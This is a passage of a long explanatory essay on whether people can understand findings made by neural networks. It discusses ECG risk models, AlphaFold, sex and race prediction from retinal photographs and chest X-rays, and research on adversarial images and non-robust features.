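# Can Humans Understand What Machines Discover? Alien Senses, Animal Minds and the Limits of Explanation

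## What it means to understand something a machine has found

Machine-discovered knowledge is a true and usable regularity, strategy, design or proof that a machine found before any person did. One example comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity that doctors have read for more than a century. Geisinger (2019), an American health system, reported that its researchers had used 1.77 million ECGs and other records from almost 400,000 patients to build a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying from any cause within a year. The program worked from the raw signal and outperformed models that used the measurements cardiologists usually take from a trace. It also worked on ECGs that a doctor had judged normal. Three cardiologists reviewed those traces and mostly could not see the pattern.

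The builders were not much better placed. Digital Trends quoted Brandon Fornwalt, who led the research, as saying it was "very difficult to know exactly what a neural network is using". Newer systems raise the same difficulty. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* describes SleepFM, a program trained on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings. It predicts 130 conditions from one night's recording. For each condition, when it compares two patients, it gives the higher risk to the one who falls ill sooner at least three times in four. "It doesn't explain that to us in English," James Zou, one of its developers, says in Stanford Bio-X's *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*.

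Can people understand findings like these, or will some always be beyond us? What would count as explaining one to a person? Telescopes and mathematical models used to improve prediction and understanding together. David Krakauer, in an essay that the Santa Fe Institute summarises, argues that the two have lately stopped improving together.

### How a network learns, and why its weights tell a reader nothing

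The ECG program is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, rather than on rules a person wrote. *Our world is a black box*, David Weinberger's 2021 essay in Aeon, uses the usual introductory example of reading handwritten digits. A traditional programmer would tell the computer that a 1 is an upright line and that an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one, but real handwriting often breaks such rules. The developers of a network instead give it thousands of images, each labelled with the correct digit, and no rules about shapes.

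Each image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, typically replacing it with zero if it is negative. The layer has many such units, each with its own weights. Their outputs go to another layer of units, and so on, until the last layer produces ten numbers, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the largest number.

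At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training then measures how far the ten numbers fall from the correct label, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After many repetitions, the network's answers are mostly right. It may only have memorised its examples, a failure known as overfitting, so the developers also test it on images not used in training. If it succeeds on those, it has found a regularity, a pattern that holds for new cases.

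Anyone with access to the finished network can print all its weights. SBS Swiss Business School's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that printing a language model's 200 billion weights in 14-point type would require roughly 46 square miles of paper, enough to cover San Francisco. Reading them at one per second without stopping would take more than 6,300 years.

Size is only part of the problem. A small digit-reading network may have some 80,000 weights, which would fit in one book, but that book would be unreadable too. If one line gives a weight of 0.31 between a certain pixel and a certain unit, the reader can't tell from it what the unit responds to. Nor can the reader tell whether a high total from the unit counts for or against an 8, because that depends on the weights in later layers, whose effect depends on everything else in the book. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with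 their weights, would even produce a very different-looking printout of a network that behaves exactly as before. A network is called opaque when a person can inspect every step and still not follow the steps as reasons.

### Four things that pass for understanding

When people say they understand a finding, they may mean that they know it is true, know why it is true, know how the machine reached it, or just that they can use it. Arguments about the limits of understanding often shift between these meanings.

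We can know that a finding is true by testing it, without a theory that explains it. This is common in medicine, where doctors knew that paracetamol lowers fever without knowing exactly how. Knowing why a finding holds means knowing what in the heart, or the molecule, produces the pattern. We can know how the machine reached its answer and still not know this, because a network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts well only because it happens to occur alongside the real cause. A doctor given a complete account of such a network would learn about the shortcut but nothing about the heart.

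It also matters what counts as using a finding. Anyone can act on a risk score that a program prints out, but applying the finding without the program is different. Weinberger observes that this is usually impossible with machine-made generalisations, because the only way to apply one is to run the model.

AlphaFold shows how far apart these can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding a shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 the main public archive held about 170,000 of them. AlphaFold, a network-based system from the company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* reports that these predictions take seconds and can be accurate at or near the level of single atoms. AlphaFold's public database holds more than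 200 million predicted structures. Two of the system's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Drug researchers build on structures from the database, generally without first checking them in the laboratory, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), a philosophical paper about the system.

It is less certain that any given structure is correct. AlphaFold provides a confidence estimate with each one, as Prospect notes, and this helps because a good average record does not show whether a particular prediction is right. But the biophysicist Julie Forman-Kay warns in Science News' *Has AlphaFold actually solved biology's protein-folding problem?* that the match with experiment is not good "across the board". Proteins that switch between two stable shapes are a known weakness. Chemistry World reports that Lauren Porter's team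 at the US National Library of Medicine tested the prediction methods on seven such proteins that were new to the methods, which got one right.

AlphaFold did little to explain why proteins fold as they do. Folding@home, a project set up to study the folding process itself, congratulated DeepMind and added that AlphaFold "doesn't explain how proteins fold". In 2025, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* still stated that science knew no general principle of folding, and that the new structures had not led anyone to one. How AlphaFold reaches its answers is also mostly unknown. Its engineers know its design and its training procedure, which the paper likens to "tweaking the numbers blindly, until it works", but they do not know what the adjusted numbers mean. Porter's results suggest that the system may be partly recalling structures from its training data.

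Does a structure that nobody has tested, from a system that nobody can follow, count as scientific knowledge? The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science also knows.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows the relevant theory or has any way of getting at it.

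It gives up the last. On this view, AlphaFold embodies a principle of protein folding, and science as an institution knows that principle even though no scientist does. This depends heavily on the paper's assumption that the network contains such a principle. The paper doesn't show that it does, and Porter's results are some evidence that it doesn't.

An easier solution is to count an untested prediction as knowledge when a well-tested method derives it from enough data. The paper objects that this shows only that the predictions are reliable, but reliability is what a chemist needs to know that a structure is correct. The objection works only against someone who also hoped to learn the reason for the structure.

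### Gaps in the senses, in concepts and in size

When people fail to understand a machine's finding, the cause may be a cognitive gap, a difference between two minds in what they can sense, conceive or hold in mind at once.

The most familiar gaps are in the senses, and people have used instruments to fill them for centuries. Nobody can feel the voltages of another person's heart, but an ECG draws them as a line on paper. The analogy with alien senses compares a network that can tell a patient's sex or race from a medical image, when doctors cannot, to a creature with a sense that humans lack.

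People and machines can have the same data and still differ in their concepts. A concept here is a representation that its owner can reuse in new situations, and that people usually name and teach. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the concept "grue", which nobody has any use for. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it by then. A person can see green and blue, and can learn the definition, without ever being inclined to sort things by it. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, suggest that networks may predict well by using features (properties of the input that a network computes and uses) that, like grue, are so unnatural to people that they hardly register as properties. They offer this as a possibility, not an established result. In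 the extreme case, people may be as unable to understand some machine findings as a dog is to understand *Hamlet*. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this state cognitive closure, in which a mind can never form the concepts it would need to understand something.

The gap in size can arise even when all the senses and concepts involved are familiar. Weinberger imagines a pattern of veins in the retina that signals coming arthritis, but only when 50 other items in the health record have particular values, which shift depending on one another. A doctor could have a name and a measurement for each item. But even if each could take only two values, there would be over a thousand trillion combinations, and there might be no rule a person could remember that picks out the right ones.

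### Four meanings of "cannot"

In 2019 three cardiologists could not see what the network had found in the ECG. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the pattern was beyond cardiologists, because it offers a method for getting a finding out of a network. It addresses a narrower question than Geisinger's, the risk of sudden cardiac death, so its results do not explain the older network.

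Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes a network that predicts sudden death from ECGs. Researchers trained it on more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients, matched to death certificates. The network classed about 2.2 percent of patients as high risk. In that group, 7 percent a year died suddenly, compared with 4.6 percent of patients flagged by the standard ultrasound test. The signal also held up in data from the United States and Taiwan. At that stage, the researchers knew the signal was real but couldn't say what it was.

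They then built a second network to draw ECGs. It started from the real trace of a low-risk patient and altered the line step by step until the first network scored it as high risk, so the researchers could watch what changed. Much of what changed was familiar to cardiologists, but a subtle slurring in the lead called aVL, one of the standard views an ECG takes of the heart, was not in the medical literature.

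A cardiologist can learn to look for that. The reason it goes with sudden death is less clear. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring, which could break up the electrical signal. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the team, calls the link preliminary, and biopsies have not yet confirmed it. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac-arrest specialist outside the team, thinks much more research is needed before doctors use the finding to choose patients for implanted defibrillators.

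So "cannot" may mean "not yet", or "not without tools", as it did here until the second network existed. It may also mean "not by one person". No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but the firm that builds it does, in the sense that each part has someone there who can answer for it. Or it may mean "never", which is a far stronger claim and needs different evidence. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* classes AlphaFold's supposed principle as strongly opaque, out of reach of every human, but documents only that nobody currently knows how to decode it. That doesn't show that decoding it is impossible, since cardiologists had also studied ECGs for decades without describing the slurring in lead aVL.

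### Weinberger's claim

Weinberger gives a reason to expect that better tools will not always help. In *Alien knowledge* (2017) he was already writing that machines sometimes reach greater accuracy than people by routes that people cannot follow. His later essay goes further and treats those routes as a cause of the accuracy. In the view he favours, models work because they relate more data, in finer detail, than any human theory could, and do not have to simplify the result for a human reader. He contrasts this with the view that inexplicability is a drawback people accept in return for useful predictions.

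If that is correct, an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out some of what made the prediction accurate. Weinberger does not deny that there are laws of nature. Given gravity, air resistance, the mass of a coin and the height of the drop, anyone can calculate how long the coin will take to fall, closely enough for ordinary purposes. An exact answer, he says, would also have to include the pigeons that stir up the air around the coin and the pull of distant stars.

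## Alien senses: networks that read sex and race from medical images

Weinberger argues from how much detail the world contains, but an older argument for limits on understanding starts from the senses. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980), the mathematician Richard Hamming wondered why mathematics, which people made up, describes the physical world so well. One of his partial answers was that evolution had fitted human minds to their surroundings, or at least to things of roughly our own size. The fit may fail elsewhere. He pointed out that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, and that some light is invisible to us, so it shouldn't surprise anyone if "there are thoughts we cannot think".

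KMWorld's column *Tools, senses, and machine learning* compares machine learning to alien senses. One example is a program that can tell a person's sex, age and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to the column, neither computer scientists nor doctors could work out what in the photographs the program was using. Researchers can now partly explain it, which makes the case a good test of the comparison.

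### From missing senses to missing thoughts

Evolution gave people receptors for some physical signals but not others. Hamming argues that because evolution also produced the human brain, the brain may have similar gaps, in the form of thoughts that no person can have.

Both facts are hard to dispute, but thoughts don't work much like receptors. The cells in the eye that detect colour respond to a fixed range of wavelengths, and combining their signals can't add the wavelengths they miss. People do reach new ideas by combining old ones, as a good example in Hamming's own essay shows. Numbers began with counting. People later added fractions, for lengths that didn't come out whole, and eventually the square roots of negative numbers, which neither count nor measure anything familiar. In the sixteenth century Gerolamo Cardano multiplied 5 + √−15 by 5 − √−15, "putting aside the mental tortures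 involved", and got 25 − (−15), or 40. He didn't need to picture √−15, because he could follow the ordinary rules of multiplication. Engineers now routinely use such numbers to analyse electric circuits.

Hamming himself doubted that evolution could explain more than a small part of the success of mathematics, because science has existed for at most about 200 generations. If evolution explains so little of what people can think, it is a weak guide to the limits of their thinking.

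The evidence also differs. A microphone picks up the sounds that dogs hear and people don't, so we can list them, but nobody can give an example of an unthinkable thought, because stating it would mean thinking it. Such thoughts may exist, as McGinn's idea of cognitive closure allows, but the comparison with a dog's hearing doesn't help us decide whether a particular finding about an eye or a chest is one of them.

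### What a missing sense hides

If a machine did have a sense that people lack, how much would we be unable to understand? In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered how bats find their way by sonar, calling out and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that shows only what it would be like for a person to live that way. Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like for the bat, because none of our senses resembles sonar.

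The physics of sonar is not out of reach at all. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres a second, and an echo has to cover the distance twice, so

distance = speed of sound × delay ÷ 2

An echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from something about 1.7 metres away, and someone deaf from birth can understand this as well as anyone else. Nagel accepted this point, and imagined a Martian scientist without sight who could understand lightning or a rainbow as physical events, but never their place in human experience.

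The usual reply to worries about missing senses is that instruments can convert quantities for which people have no receptor into ones they can perceive. In 1800 William Herschel discovered infrared light by holding thermometers just beyond the red end of a spectrum, where he could see nothing, and observing that the temperature rose. In 1938 Donald Griffin, then a student, took some bats to the physicist G. W. Pierce, who had built a device that made ultrasound audible, and it picked up their calls. Herschel and Griffin detected these signals without learning, or needing to learn, what it is like to sense them directly.

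### The same pixels

That reply doesn't carry over directly to a retinal photograph, because the doctor and the network receive the same photograph. The network often gets fewer pixels, since developers usually shrink the images first. The doctor and the network differ in what they get out of the picture, and there is no missing signal that a thermometer or an ultrasound detector could pick up.

One possible explanation for this gap is that a patient's race can be identified in an X-ray from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, rather than from the body's structure. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated this possibility in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. A program can count those pixels instantly, but a radiologist looking at the same picture sees ribs and lungs and has no impression of the totals.

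Part of the difficulty is sensory, because the eye can't separate very similar shades, and increasing the contrast may help. But more contrast won't help people who don't know what to look for. They need a tool that shows what the network computes from the picture, as the second ECG network did by redrawing heart traces until their risk scores changed. Whether instruments can translate a network's "sense" therefore depends on how much of the computation such tools can reveal. Researchers have tried hardest to do this with retinal photographs.

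### Sex in a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, mostly at Google, wanted a cheap way to estimate heart risk. The retina is one of the few places where a doctor can see blood vessels without cutting into the body. The team trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, then tested the networks on 12,026 other participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease.

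For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one man's photograph and one woman's at random. The AUC is the probability that the network gives the man's photograph the higher score for "male", so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect network earns 1. For quantities such as age, the team compared the network's average error with the error from always guessing the average. These are the British results:

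| Predicted from the photograph | Network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
| Age | 3.3 years off | 7.1 years off |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg off | 14.6 mmHg off |
| Body mass index | 3.3 points off | 3.6 points off |

The result for sex was startling because ophthalmologists had never learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's. When researchers later showed 26 of them pairs of photographs and asked which was the man's, they were right 52 percent of the time. The network did much worse on body mass index. The original aim was to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. On that task the network scored 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator, and combining the two predictions also gave 0.72. These estimates are rough because few test patients had such events, but they give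 no sign that the network had found a heart risk that the calculator misses.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. A year later, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported on a network also trained on UK Biobank. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its AUC as 0.93. The network classified 86.5 percent of photographs correctly, but only 78.6 percent of those from another source. So the signal is real, but some of what a network learns about sex may apply only to the collection it was trained on.

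### Finding the signal and teaching it

Poplin and colleagues made a first attempt to explain the predictions with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. To produce the maps, they had to train smaller, less accurate networks. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78 percent of cases and the blood vessels in 71 percent.

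A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not which features in those parts mattered. The highlighted areas can also vary. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a 2025 study of people with diabetic eye disease, the maps for men highlighted the optic disc and the outer vessels. The maps for women highlighted the macula, the central area responsible for sharp vision, and little of the disc.

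Another approach was to measure features that eye doctors had already named. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same researchers, who combined measurements such as the shape of the optic disc, the colour around it and the paths of the vessels. In young adults, these predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. In women, for example, the disc was more oval and one of the main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. It isn't clear that a network uses any of these features. The researchers also tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so some false positives are likely.

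That criticism comes from Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), they tried to avoid the problem by using a network only as a source of hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs. They trained the network to classify sex and had a program alter photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or strongly female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these pictures and from heat maps, the team wrote down 14 predictions, such as that men's vessels branch more. Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again on another 400. In men, the vessels had greater total length, more branches and more nodes (roughly, the points where vessels fork or end). They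 also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The researchers tested whether people could learn to see this, using the 26 ophthalmologists mentioned above and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs and picked the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs that showed the right answer after each one. In a second round of 100 pairs, without feedback, both groups' accuracy rose from 52 to 66 percent. The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage before or after training.

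A score on pairs measures the same thing as an AUC, so the trainees' 66 percent can be compared directly with the networks' results. Delavari and colleagues' network, trained on only 3,306 photographs, scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They suggest that people had learned all that could be learned from this network. But everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible for the result. The five differences are also very small. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, with so much variation that someone who always picked the photograph with more nodes as the man's would be right about 58 percent of the time, if the counts follow a bell curve. Even if all five differences were independent, using them together would give only about 65 percent, and they plainly overlap, since vessels with more branches also have more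 nodes. The trainees may also have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had put into words.

The first network reached 0.97, and these findings explain only part of that accuracy. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* calls the features behind the result elusive, even with heat maps and measurements. There may simply be many of them. By the same arithmetic, about 80 independent differences, each as faint as the difference in the number of nodes, would be enough for 0.97. An ophthalmologist could understand each one and still be unable to add up all 80 by eye. The network's advantage would then be the number of differences it can combine, with no alien sense or concept involved. But a large network may instead rely on a few strong features that nobody has described, and the published results don't show which explanation is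 correct.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) looked for such features with a more refined tool. They trained a second network to redraw medical images while preserving whatever affected the first network's answer. A program then turned individual features of the redrawn image up or down and recorded which ones changed the answer most. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists tried to identify each feature from the results.

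In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised a network's estimate of the chance that the patient had low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The panel guessed that eyeliner was a marker for women of reproductive age, who more often have low haemoglobin. In retinal photographs, a network was more likely to classify the patient as male when the blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were more visible. Earlier research suggested the reverse. The panel suspected that this came from a peculiarity of the data, such as a difference in short-sightedness between the men and women in it.

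Beginners learned to see some of the retinal signal in 15 minutes, but most of the large network's advantage over them remains unexplained. People can also see and name a feature, as with the choroid, without knowing whether it differs between men's and women's eyes in general.

### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists assumed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that networks could, and spent most of their paper trying, without success, to find out how. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Other networks identified race from hand and neck X-rays and chest CT scans, and somewhat less well from mammograms (AUC 0.81).

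The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, noting that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Race in this sense is not a property of any organ or tissue, so a network must be using features that correlate with it in a particular group of patients. These might be differences in the body, effects of diet or living conditions, or differences in how hospitals treat and image people.

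The team tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave only 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up. The networks still scored about 0.95 for Black patients. But training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC to 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other results indicate, although a smaller training set could also cause such a drop.

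The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter blurs a picture, keeping only gradual changes such as the broad light and dark areas of a chest. A high-pass filter keeps rapid changes, such as edges and fine texture. Networks trained on heavily filtered images of either kind still did well, even on high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole, and they still did better than chance when the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

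Many ordinary cues would together produce the results of these tests, even though the results sound like evidence of a strange property that pervades the entire image. They come closer to Hamming's dog than any others in this section. If a dozen features go along with race in a set of X-rays, removing one leaves eleven, and a network trained afresh on the altered images will learn to use those. The same reasoning explains an apparent conflict over bone. Lang and colleagues found that making the bones in a chest X-ray more conspicuous made a network more likely to predict that the patient was Black, while Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict race without bone. Both can be right, because a network may use a feature that it doesn't need. Gichoya and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no way to check whether some bone remained in their altered images.

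### How the picture was taken

Differences in how hospitals take X-rays are another possible explanation, but Gichoya and colleagues thought they had largely ruled this out. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race. They added that in two of the three collections, all patients had gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

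That presumption now looks doubtful. Even within one hospital, staff take chest X-rays in two main ways. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters from behind. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam enters from the front. The two views differ visibly, including in the apparent height of the collarbones. Lang and colleagues found that, in X-rays from MIMIC, a Boston source that Gichoya and colleagues had also used, the ratio of White to Black patients differed between the two views. Collarbone height was one of the features that affected the Lang network's prediction of race.

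*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that technical settings affect networks' predictions of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), summarising the research to date, lists view position as a major contributor.

View position can't be the only cue. For a feature with just two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other had bedside X-rays, knowing the view would give an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points, which no ordinary hospital would produce. The network must also be using other imaging settings, and probably differences in the body such as bone density, which diet and environment may partly cause.

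This matters because earlier research had found that programs for reading chest X-rays wrongly classed Black patients as healthy more often than White ones. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that a network able to recognise race might be using it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The 2024 study found that correcting for the technical settings reduced the tendency to miss disease. But the ability to predict race doesn't prove that a diagnostic network uses it. The 2026 paper describes work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who looked for traces of race inside networks trained to detect disease. They found small differences between groups, but a network trained only on everyday photographs showed differences of about the same size. This suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned little or nothing about race as a shortcut.

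The X-ray result is therefore less mysterious than it was in 2022, when every explanation the researchers tried seemed to fail. Some of the cues are visible bones, including the collarbones, and others come from the way staff took the picture. How much each contributes is still unclear, and the bones don't obviously explain the result on filtered images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. One guess is that portable machines leave a distinctive fine grain that survives the filter.

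## Useful patterns that look like noise: adversarial images

The results on filtered X-rays suggest that networks use patterns people don't see, but patterns that nobody can identify are hard to study. Adversarial images allow a more direct test because researchers can add the patterns to a picture themselves.

An adversarial image is one altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a network recognises a panda in a photograph, then calls it a gibbon after a change that people can't see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this change is smaller than one step on the 255-step brightness scale of ordinary image files, so such a file couldn't store it.

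To make an adversarial image, a program uses the same calculation as in training, but adjusts the image's pixels instead of the model's weights. It changes each pixel slightly to make the wrong answer more likely, keeping the changes small enough that the picture looks the same.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of colour values in a typical photograph given to a network, and the weights are equal in size but may be positive or negative. Random noise raises the sum through some inputs and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels out. If every input instead changes in the direction that raises the sum, nothing cancels, and the sum typically moves √150,000, or nearly 390, times as far as it would with random noise of the same size.

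An adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others that have different designs and were trained on different pictures. This would be odd if such images only exposed flaws particular to each network, as researchers often assumed.

### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share this weakness because they learn the same real patterns, which people don't notice. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. Take a task with two classes, dogs labelled +1 and cats labelled −1. A feature f, scaled so that its average over all images is zero, is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

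average of label × f(image) > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree after the most damaging alteration allowed:

average of label × f(image after the worst alteration) > 0

A non-robust feature passes only the first test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ear shape scores 0.8 on the first test and an alteration can lower this by at most 0.1. Its score on the second test is 0.7, so it is robust. A faint texture might score 0.3 on the first test, but if the same alteration can lower that by 0.5, its score on the second is −0.2, and the texture now indicates the wrong animal. The texture is still a good clue in unaltered photographs, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from using it.

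To test whether such features exist, the team trained one ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and another on part of the larger ImageNet collection, with nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They then used each network to alter its training photographs. A photograph of a cat might change so slightly that people still saw a cat, while the network classified it as a deer. The researchers then labelled it "deer". After they had done this throughout the training set, nearly every picture looked mislabelled to people.

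They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In one version, they chose each picture's new label at random. In the other, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so all cats became "deer", all deer became "dogs", and so on.

| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
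| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class relabelled as another | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from ears or body shape would have called cats deer and been wrong about almost every normal photograph. The new network must have relied heavily on the faint patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns must also occur in normal photographs of deer, or they would not have helped the network recognize them.

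About 58 percent of the categories in the nine groups were kinds of dog, so a network that always answered "dog" would score nearly as high as the ImageNet figure of 64.4 percent. But in this version the network had no reason to favour that answer, because no actual dog had the label "dog" and at most about a tenth of the training pictures carried it.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained a network on pictures that a program kept altering to make it misclassify them, which pushed it towards robust features. This network classified 90.8 percent of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about four and a half points less than the ordinary network. On adversarial images it scored 70.9 percent, while the ordinary network scored zero.

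That gives some support to Weinberger's view that accuracy depends on detail people can't follow. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features. The loss of accuracy was small, though, and might disappear with more data, which they expect robust training to need.

### Flukes, copies and shortcuts

The online journal Distill published several comments on the experiment, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Gabriel Goh showed that when the new labels are random, the alterations can carry traces of robust features, perhaps making a cat very slightly more deer-shaped. This could explain a little of the accuracy in that version. It can't explain the accuracy in the version that labelled all cats "deer", because the visible features there point firmly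 to the wrong answer.

Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial images that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial images therefore exploit the flaws of a particular network. The team agreed, and said it had never claimed that all adversarial images come from useful features.

Eric Wallace thought that the second network might simply be copying the first, which had supplied its labels. He showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels. For example, a mediocre network might label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A second network trained on such labels learns the same association, which often gives the right answer. The team replied that copying can pass on only what the first network had learned, so the second network would have failed on normal photographs if the alterations had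 contained only flukes.

The reply succeeds, but Wallace's point still matters. A model can learn from wrong labels using features anyone can see, such as green grass, so this kind of learning doesn't by itself show that the features are invisible. The evidence that people can't see the features in these images is how small the alterations are. Spread evenly, they come to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value.

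Other work supports the idea that networks use detail that means nothing to people. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, also writing in Distill, described networks that learned to classify pictures from fine detail alone. Haohan Wang's team at Carnegie Mellon University found that removing fine detail from images made networks less accurate, according to Communications of the ACM.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly informative feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They prepared pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways: using labels as usual, matching two modified copies of a picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then checked how well a simple classifier could sort images using what each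 network had learned.

Li and colleagues expressed each result as a fraction of the accuracy achieved with natural pictures. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, non-robust features reached 0.65 after training with labels, 0.14 after training on noise removal and 0.07 after training on matching. Robust features reached 0.88, 0.86 and 0.78. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one method of learning.

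These features are clearly not much use for general purposes, but they could still carry true information about the photograph and fail both tests because they are delicate. The matching task typically crops and recolours the pictures, which may destroy a fragile pattern. Details too faint to see also do little to help a network fill in missing patches.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause. Superposition means a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. An adversarial image might exploit that interference without containing any useful pattern. But such an explanation also has to account for the second network's success on normal photographs.

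### What people can see

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests two possible reasons why people miss these patterns in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Our eyes may not be sharp enough, or our minds may be unable to make sense of fine detail scattered across a whole image. Magnification would solve only the first problem. When researchers magnify the alteration that makes a model label the panda a gibbon, people can see it but find no meaningful structure in it.

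Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images affect people. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The alterations were designed to fool ten networks, with added blurring to imitate the human eye. These alterations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, much more than in the panda example, so people could notice them. For comparison, some pictures had the same alteration flipped upside down.

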